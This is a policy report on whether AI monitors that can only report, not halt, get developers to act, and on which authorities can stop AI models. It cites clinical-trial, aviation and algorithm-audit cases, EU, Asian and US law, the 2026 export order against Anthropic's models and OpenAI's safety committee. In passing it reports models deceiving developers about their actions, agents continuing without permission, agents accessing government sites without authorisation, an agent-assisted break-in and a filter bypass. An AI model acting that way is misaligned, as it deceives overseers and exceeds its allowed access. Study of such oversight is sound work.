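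Other rules use a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments were equally good. Researchers often treat a p-value below 5% as evidence of a real difference. But a committee that checks the data five times and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5% has about a 14% chance of stopping a trial of two equally good treatments. One common remedy, the Haybittle–Peto boundary, requires a p-value below 0.1% at each early check.

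Suppose 500 patients receive each treatment and 22 die on the old one. If 40 died on the new one, the difference would pass the usual 5% test, but crossing the stricter boundary would take about 50 deaths. Many committees accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit from the new treatment. They can also use their judgement, since the boundary is only a guide.

The parties agree on the boundary before they know whom it will inconvenience, as with NASA's crosswind limit. In *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, the steering committee learns only whether the monitors recommend continuing. It doesn't see the interim results, so it has little evidence to use against a recommendation to stop.

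A sponsor that rejects the advice may also have to explain why. Under the protocol *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)*, a sponsor that doesn't fully follow the advice must send it to the ethics committee, along with the reasons for not following it. Ethics committees can often withdraw their approval of a trial, so the advice reaches a body that may be able to halt the trial.

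There seems to be no public count of how often sponsors follow such advice. Open refusals appear rare, but the reports are usually confidential, and most recommend continuing, which is easy for sponsors to accept.

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring committee told the company and the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases that it was concerned the announcement relied on outdated data. The institute published that concern within a day, and on 25 March AstraZeneca announced an updated figure of 76%. The committee had no power over the company's announcements, but a government institute was willing to publicise its objection, and AstraZeneca still needed a regulator's approval to sell the vaccine in the United States. The correction was also small, and the data for it already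 existed.

### AI products that changed after a report

A company that changes an AI product after a critical report may have been planning the change anyway. The best evidence on this point comes from Gender Shades, an audit by the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested how accurately products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ identified the gender of faces, and found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. They sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018.

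All three companies released new versions within seven months of receiving the results. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. In August 2018, researchers ran the test again and added Amazon and Kairos. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31% and Kairos's was 23%, while Microsoft's largest gap between any two groups had shrunk to 1.5 points. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving, but the comparison makes it likely that the first audit caused much of the change.

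The improvement may have been narrow. *Saving Face (2020)* found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. It suggested that audits might give companies a reason to fix only what auditors measure.

In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the company's algorithm for cropping pictures seemed to favour white faces. Their complaints clearly led Twitter to investigate, as it had immediately promised to do. According to *Can AI be Auditable? (2025)*, Twitter's own team confirmed the bias, and the company stopped using the algorithm for most image previews. It showed the whole picture instead.

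Reports have also caused changes that didn't last. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear running on an OpenAI model, had discussed sexual fetishes and explained how to light matches. CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) quotes the head of FoloToy, the bear's maker, as saying that the company had withdrawn all its AI toys after PIRG raised its concerns. The report almost certainly prompted the withdrawal, since FoloToy itself credited it. OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reported that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy's access for breaking its policies. But AFP soon found the bear on sale again at the same price, with a chatbot from a different company.

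In January 2026 Google removed AI-written summaries for some searches about liver tests after The Guardian showed the company that they were misleading. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that the summaries were gone. Google would not comment on individual removals, so the main evidence that The Guardian prompted them is the timing. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) noted that slightly reworded searches could still produce a summary.

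Unlike these products, GPT-6.1 Astra was a frontier model awaiting release. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch the model in October because its own researchers had found problems in testing. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to continue a task without asking permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems gave these results as the reason, and they are specific enough to be convincing.

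Still, the researchers' warning came at a favourable time. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) noted that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were to meet President Trump the next day. The same test results might have had less influence a year earlier. OpenAI also expected its next models to be more capable, so delaying this one may have lost it only a few months of sales.

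Anthropic announced a six-week delay of its latest model in November 2026. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company wanted time to develop new protections, and that Dario Amodei might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. No public evidence shows that a particular monitor's report led to the decision, so the delay isn't evidence for or against the effectiveness of monitors who can only report.

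Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied a larger set of cases, 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms around the world. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, mostly by choice. For example, Oregon's human services department had worked for four years on a tool for screening child welfare calls, but decided to drop it two weeks after an Associated Press story about it. A US senator had contacted the department during those two weeks. When owners would not cooperate, courts sometimes ended an algorithm's use, but this took much longer. In Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours on one case about care benefits.

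The figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate, because the researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, and warnings that nobody noticed would rarely have qualified. The researchers also relied on public statements, and an organisation that abandons an algorithm to save money may prefer to say it did so for ethical reasons.

### What the successes have in common

The table compares the clearest cases, including METR's test of Anthropic's internal monitoring.

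| Case | Public before the change? | Legal duty to answer? | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaplane manual | Yes | No | Rewrite instructions | Adopted |
| Train control | Yes | Yes | Re-equip railways | Installed by 2020, on Congress's orders |
| AstraZeneca's figure | Yes | No | Publish newer data | Updated in three days |
| Gender Shades | Yes | No | Improve a classifier | New versions within seven months |
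| Twitter's cropping | Yes | No | Show whole pictures | Mostly withdrawn |
| Kumma | Yes | No | Stop selling a toy | Withdrawn, then sold again |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No | No | Give up a release | Release dropped |
| METR's pilot | No | No | Fix a bug | Fixed within 24 hours |

In every success, the report reached someone who could make the change. Many warnings about AI don't meet this condition. Johnson and colleagues found that when one customer dropped an algorithm, the vendor often went on selling it to others. OpenAI suspended the toymaker FoloToy after PIRG's report but could not stop it from selling the bear with another company's chatbot.

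Publicity often helps, and Johnson and colleagues found that owners responded faster to criticism that spread widely. But it was not needed in METR's pilot and was not enough for train control. A legal duty to answer seems to matter even less on its own. The FAA has such a duty and has refused a third of the recommendations that the NTSB closed in the past two years. Twitter had no such duty and responded immediately. The duty may still be useful for warnings too technical to attract the press, because an agency cannot leave them unanswered.

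How easily a company can act on a report explains more of the pattern. Most of the quick successes required a company to rewrite, update or withdraw something it could easily replace. Johnson and colleagues similarly found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms that other systems depended on. GPT-6.1 Astra is the main exception, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the company lost by dropping it.

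The effects of liability and the threat of regulation are harder to separate from those of other factors. Companies rarely admit that they acted for fear of a lawsuit, and Gender Shades succeeded when no federal law on facial recognition was imminent. Liability can also fall on someone who can't fix the product. In Arkansas, where a court ruled against an algorithm for allocating home care, the state paid the settlement and the vendor paid nothing. Threats of regulation achieved little for train control, though an actual law achieved a great deal.

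These conditions can partly substitute for one another. In the earlier example of a release worth 100, the firm would bear 500 of the harm and would halt only if the chance of danger exceeded 20%. Suppose that ignoring a published warning would double the harm the firm bears, because courts and customers would be less forgiving. The firm would then halt at any chance above 10%. If a repair costing 10 would also remove the danger, the firm would make it at any chance above 1%, which is below society's 2% threshold for cancelling the release. A monitor without the power to halt can therefore expect to succeed often when repairs are cheap, and much less often when the only remedy is to give up a valuable model.

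Most of the successes also came after the product was in use and involved small, recurring harms. Twitter could take months to replace its cropping algorithm because each bad crop did limited damage. A report that took seven months to bring about a change would be of little use if a model's first serious failure was a catastrophe, or if anyone could already download its weights.

### Do people speak more freely to a monitor without power?

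People may tell a monitor who can't punish them things they wouldn't tell an enforcer. The best-known evidence comes from American aviation. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's crew.

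In 1975, the FAA set up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no such power, began running the scheme the following year. NASA removes the names from reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports promptly. Pilots, controllers and others have since sent in more than two million reports.

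The scheme introduced two things together for people who reported: a listener who could not punish them and a promise of leniency. The promise alone might have been enough. The FAA also kept its power to ground pilots and aircraft, so the scheme is evidence for separating the people who listen from the people who enforce, but little evidence about whether anyone should have the power to enforce.

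The NTSB also has some power over the people it might interview. It can subpoena evidence, and it hears appeals from pilots and mechanics when the FAA acts against their certificates. Its judges closed 295 cases in 2025. People still talk to its investigators, though nobody knows how much more they would say if the NTSB lacked these powers.

An engineer at an AI company has less to fear from an evaluator than from her employer. After OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026, knowing that METR couldn't halt a release would be little comfort to her. She would need confidentiality and protection from retaliation, which an evaluator with a veto could offer just as well. Managers, however, might show a worrying test result to an evaluator without a veto but keep it from one who could use it to stop their project, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. Developers might also be less willing to invite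 an evaluator with a veto.

The power to halt deployment can also help monitors get information. European notified bodies, for example, get it by threatening to refuse a certificate. The threat works well for documents whose existence the examiner can infer, but badly for a suspicion that an engineer has never written down.

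## Which public authorities can order an AI model stopped?

The railways installed automatic train control only after Congress made it compulsory, so the NTSB's success depended on Congress's power to give orders. A monitor who finds a dangerous AI model may likewise need a public authority that can stop it. Few AI laws create such an authority. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it relied on export rules.

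### Forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, from statutes and an executive order to technical standards and companies' safety frameworks. He looked for three kinds of binding rule: a power for a public authority to order a halt, a duty on a company to carry out a halt, and a requirement to build in a way to halt. Seven instruments contain at least one of these. Only the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and an older Korean law cover halting a system in operation. The other four cover halting a service or someone's right to use it.

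| Instrument | Who can stop the system, or order a stop | What triggers the stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Human overseers, deployers, providers and national authorities; the European Commission for general-purpose models | A risk or a breach, depending on the provision |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
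| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The Minister of Science and ICT | A breach of safety duties |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers and regulators | Illegal content, or a refusal to correct it |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers and regulators | A major security threat, or a refusal to make corrections |
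| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider, which must revoke a customer's licence | The customer disables the labelling of AI-generated content |

The count somewhat understates authorities' power to stop AI systems. Thirteen of the forty instruments are similar statutes on companion chatbots from twelve US states, and none of them includes a power to order a stop. If those thirteen counted as one, the result would be seven out of 28. The survey also leaves out laws about activities in which people use AI. Such a law may let an official stop an AI system even if it never mentions AI. Texas, for example, must suspend or restrict an automated vehicle that is not in safe condition. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI shut off ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks.

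An authority must also be able to tell when to use its power. Perez found that in almost every instrument, the authority depends on the regulated company for what it knows about the danger. He contrasts this with aviation, rail and petrochemicals, where regulators rely on companies just as heavily but have built institutions to question what companies tell them.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The provider must build in a "stop" button or something similar that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state", a term the Act does not define. The deployer, the organisation using the system, chooses the overseer, and no public authority has the right to press the button.

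Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. For example, a hospital that noticed its triage software missing heart attacks would have to stop using it. Other hospitals could keep using the same software until they noticed the problem themselves, or until the provider or an authority acted.

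Articles 79 to 83 set out the powers of market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police products on sale. Under Article 79, an authority that finds that a risky system breaches the Act must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the operator does not act, the authority must restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system itself. A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use, which is how an authority can stop a running system. Article 80 deals with providers who wrongly class a system as not high-risk. Under Article 81, once the Commission finds a national measure against a non-compliant system justified, every member state must act against that system.

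Article 82 is the most useful of these provisions to a monitor. It covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, and it requires the authority to make the operator remove the risk. A tester with evidence of such a danger would not have to show that anyone had broken a rule. Article 83, by contrast, concerns formal failures such as missing documentation.

The Commission oversees general-purpose models like GPT-6 Astra. Article 93 lets it request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. If withdrawing the model from Europe would cost the company €10 million a day, 60 days of compliance would cost as much as the maximum fine, so the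 fine alone might not persuade it to comply. Article 90 also lets a scientific panel of independent experts alert the Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model. This is a full escalation right, because the alert goes to a body with the authority to halt the model.

Perez points out a weakness in the Act, which can shift the duty to take corrective action to a company less able to stop the system. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, can become its legal provider. The company that trained the underlying model and still runs it must then cooperate with the new provider, but no longer has the provider's duty to take corrective action.

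The powers in Articles 79 to 83 and Article 93 have applied since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start on the same day, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to start them in December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, the stop-button requirement and the deployer's duty to suspend do not yet apply, and national authorities have few high-risk breaches to act on. No authority appears to have used the Act so far to take an AI system off the market.

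### Korea and Vietnam

Korea's older law has the broadest emergency trigger. The head of any central agency may ask a developer, provider or user of an AI system to activate an "emergency shutdown", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could ask a company to activate one that does not exist. The law also does not specify which agency should act when several could. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a breach, but only after an investigation.

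Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national allocation of responsibility. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall the system. A state agency can also require suspension or recall when necessary, whether or not they have acted. A monitor who discovered a danger before it caused harm would have no incident to cite. However, a temporary rule lets the authority request suspension of systems that were already running when the law took effect if it judges that they risk causing serious harm.

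### California and New York require reports

American state laws on AI mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, whose current version takes effect on 1 January 2027, describes this kind of incident in the same words and requires developers to report to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Both laws require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

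Neither law specifies what the recipient must do next or authorizes it to interrupt the model. SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers. A California official could learn within a day that a model was about to cause a death, but would have to find the authority to stop it elsewhere.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and all the derivatives they controlled. They would also have had to state in advance when they would do so and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The closest California's AI law now comes to a shutdown requirement is in the AI Transparency Act, under which a provider that learns a customer has disabled the system's content labels must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours. Other customers can keep using the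 system.

### How the US government withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters that blocked dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend against hackers.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found prompts that got past Fable 5's filters. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Amazon took its concern to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. As a monitor, Amazon had no authority over Anthropic's release, but it had access to people who could find such authority.

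In a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, the Commerce Department demanded that the company cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from the models. Axios' sources said Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in time, so it cut off everyone.

#### Legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. The department had often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

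Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, although the order covered all foreign nationals. The letter also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The order is open to legal challenge because users of Fable 5 never receive the model. They send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers. Letting a foreigner in the United States use a technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Under Commerce's earlier rules, potential access was not a release, and cloud computing was a service outside export control. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might ask a model enough questions to train a copy of it. The Harvard essay describes that argument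 as a stretch. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but observed that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted that existing law covered it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

#### Evidence and objections

The letter contained no explanation of the danger. Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case. He said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that officials used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official complained to Fox Business of Anthropic's "recklessness" (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls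 on latest AI models*).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and within reach of other public models. It also argued that withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases, because no company can yet make a model's filters resist every bypass. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

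Anthropic's own later tests supported its position. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If so, taking Fable 5 offline did very little to keep the exploit from attackers. Anthropic also reported that government testers had examined its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency withdrawal. On the disclosed evidence, the order looks more like an unnecessary stop than one that prevented harm, though the government may have known something it could not publish.

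Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, as they would an application for an export licence. Skipping that review let the government act within three days of the release but removed a chance to catch a mistake.

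Rozenshtein reports a suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with similar hacking ability. These facts don't prove a bad motive, but without a published standard of evidence, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the order was an honest mistake or retaliation.

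#### Restart

There were no published restart conditions, so Anthropic and the government negotiated them. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day.

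Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt notice of serious bypasses and computing power for government tests. It is unclear which of these promises, if any, the government required. The company also began drafting an industry scale that would rate bypasses by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. If officials and developers had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they could at least have discussed the technique's severity in the same terms.

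### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks before the letter to Anthropic. The order directed officials to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The relevant section states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance, so the order provided no basis for withdrawing Anthropic's models.

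Later that June, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would start with a small number of organisations vetted by the government, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The company said such a process should not become the long-term default. The wider release followed around 9 July. Sacks, who had presented the government's case against Anthropic, now warned that restricting America's best models would undermine its strategy in the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

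OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just watched the government take a rival's main product offline. Kessler later made the implied threat fairly plain when he told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), written from the opposite political direction, makes the related point that saying no licence is required means little if the government can restrict an uncleared model soon after its release.

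This informal power may be weaker than it looks because it depends on an interpretation of export law that a court could reject, and a developer with enough at stake might challenge it. It is also more useful to officials who want a short delay than to a monitor with an unwelcome finding, because the monitor has no procedure for requesting a halt or learning why the government declined to order one. A small group of researchers probably could not reach a cabinet secretary the way Amazon could.

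In September, the President and six AI companies signed an accord that recommends four layers of controls and audits but has no provision for halting a model. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### The bills before Congress

Several bills would replace these improvised halts with a legal power. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

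| Proposal | Who could halt | What they could halt | On what basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | The federal government, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department | Dangerous advanced models | Results of evaluations, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The same | The release of any advanced model without approval | The regulator has not approved it |
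| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | The same | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities that is too fast | Evaluations, with government evaluators inside companies |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A model in operation | An incident of a kind the bill defines |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would change the default most, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If officials had unresolved doubts, the model would stay off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to act to stop a release, so officials who were unsure or busy might let it go ahead.

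Licensing at release puts tests under pressure to finish quickly, because developers want to launch quickly. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described this drawback to Axios in June. She preferred regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company, whether or not it plans to release them. The SAFE AI draft comes closer to her suggestion because it would put evaluators inside the companies, although Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

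The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to Policy Gradients. It would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Representative Lori Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, as do MONITOR and SAFE AI.

Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). According to Perez, no earlier American proposal would have let a public authority halt an AI system that is already running. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. The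 Secretary could order any of these measures after an incident that meets the bill's definition, and the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records.

An order to the developer might not stop an AI agent. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt one: the model, the agent's connections to other services, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. A different company may control each. Even if the developer stops the model, instructions the agent has already sent can take effect. The Kill Switch bill does not cover the servers, chips or power supply, and does not specify the order in which to apply its four measures.

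The definition of an incident will determine how useful a monitor's warning can be. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared state laws with the Great American AI Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed. Under the federal draft, an event could count as a critical safety incident without causing actual harm, which would help a monitor who found a danger early. But the draft's definition left out models that deceive their developers, which the state laws include.

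Under MONITOR, a halt would naturally end when the regulator approves the model. A suspension under the other proposals would need an end date or restart conditions. Without them, a company could face an open-ended negotiation like Anthropic's in June, perhaps with officials who had less reason to hurry.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on another bill, which would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers leaked in October. Anthropic's chief executive had said in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the company's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought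 it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI had offered its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, in June. It proposed that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) conduct mandatory evaluations of the most capable models before release. Khan (2026), in a commentary with the same title, criticised the plan because CAISI could not block a release and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline.

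With a deadline like this, the strength of the rule depends on the evaluator's budget. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and CAISI can finish only 12 of the 20 evaluations on time. The other eight models would reach the public without a completed evaluation. Under a licensing law such as MONITOR, those eight would have to wait, even if some were safe. Developers would then have a strong reason to lobby for a better-funded regulator, whereas under OpenAI's plan a slow evaluator would cause them little trouble.

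Even when CAISI finished in time, it could only advise. Its advice could still have some force, because OpenAI's plan included liability for severe harms, and a company that ignored a government warning would probably find a later lawsuit harder to defend. But Khan pointed out that the plan stated liability only as a principle and did not define "severe risk", a term that several of its provisions relied on.

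### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also ask a court to intervene. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

Courts can be effective once they act, because a company that defies an injunction risks punishment for contempt. A court also hears both sides and gives reasons, which the Commerce Department did not do in June. But SB 53 does not provide for injunctions against dangerous models, so any request to halt OpenAI's work would have to rely on other law.

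California sued 120 days after OpenAI shut down the evaluation that had produced the attack. Courts can issue preliminary injunctions well before trial, after weighing the state's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. To get one, California would need evidence that the danger was continuing, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence.

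## Do halting powers held inside a company survive commercial pressure?

In October 2025, before California sued OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring. In return, OpenAI agreed in writing that a committee above its management could halt a release. Anthropic relies on a trust that chooses directors, and several developers have promised to pause under certain conditions.

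### The agreements with Delaware and California

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later created a company to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed to free that company from the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, and OpenAI's charitable mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. She therefore had unusual leverage, as did California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

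The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI dated 27 October. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the terms that Delaware's attorney general obtained. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit's board. It can require safety measures, and it can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

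OpenAI had already said in a February 2025 update on its safety commitments that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved (OpenAI, 2025). But OpenAI could have withdrawn that policy at any time, whereas it now has to answer to two state officials if it breaks the agreements.

On safety and security, the company's directors must also consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Under this rule, directors in the earlier example of a release worth 100 would have to use something like society's threshold of 2% instead of the firm's 20%.

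It doesn't exclude every commercial argument, though. A director may sincerely believe that humanity will be worse off if a less careful rival takes the lead, and vote to release for that reason. A director thinking about the share price could cast the same vote, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell the two apart.

It is also unclear whether the committee can halt development as well as releases. It oversees both development and deployment, but the published wording mentions halting only in connection with releases, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, notes that the committee's powers must match its earlier practice. A document from September 2024 apparently describes that practice, but OpenAI has not published it.

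### Who sits on the committee, and whom it depends on

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He does not sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. Sam Altman left the committee when OpenAI reorganised it in September 2024, after which its members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

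Paul Christiano, who helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI would probably have picked someone else if it had wanted a compliant overseer.

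The nonprofit's board is supposed to supervise the company, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements. Christiano's appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, met the requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, out of the ten who served before Christiano arrived. One of the six is D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer. These ties are a reason for concern, but they don't show how anyone votes. D'Angelo was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not answered the outlet's questions about how it would protect the foundation's independence.

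Investors have a limited way to push back. Shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. The foundation held 26% of the shares after the restructuring. If each share carries one vote and the foundation opposes a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Shareholders cannot remove Kolter and Christiano this way because neither is on the company's board.

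The foundation's wealth may be a more serious problem. Not For Private Gain estimates that the foundation's shares are worth about $190 billion. If a halted release reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would have about $1.9 billion less for its charitable work. It will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned in its 2025 statement that this could bias the committee towards speed.

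The committee needs people who can question what the company tells it. Its members are part-time directors, and the Not For Private Gain coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The coalition took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't think of the nonprofit as an overseer. But Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may only have been describing who does the research.

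### What the committee has done

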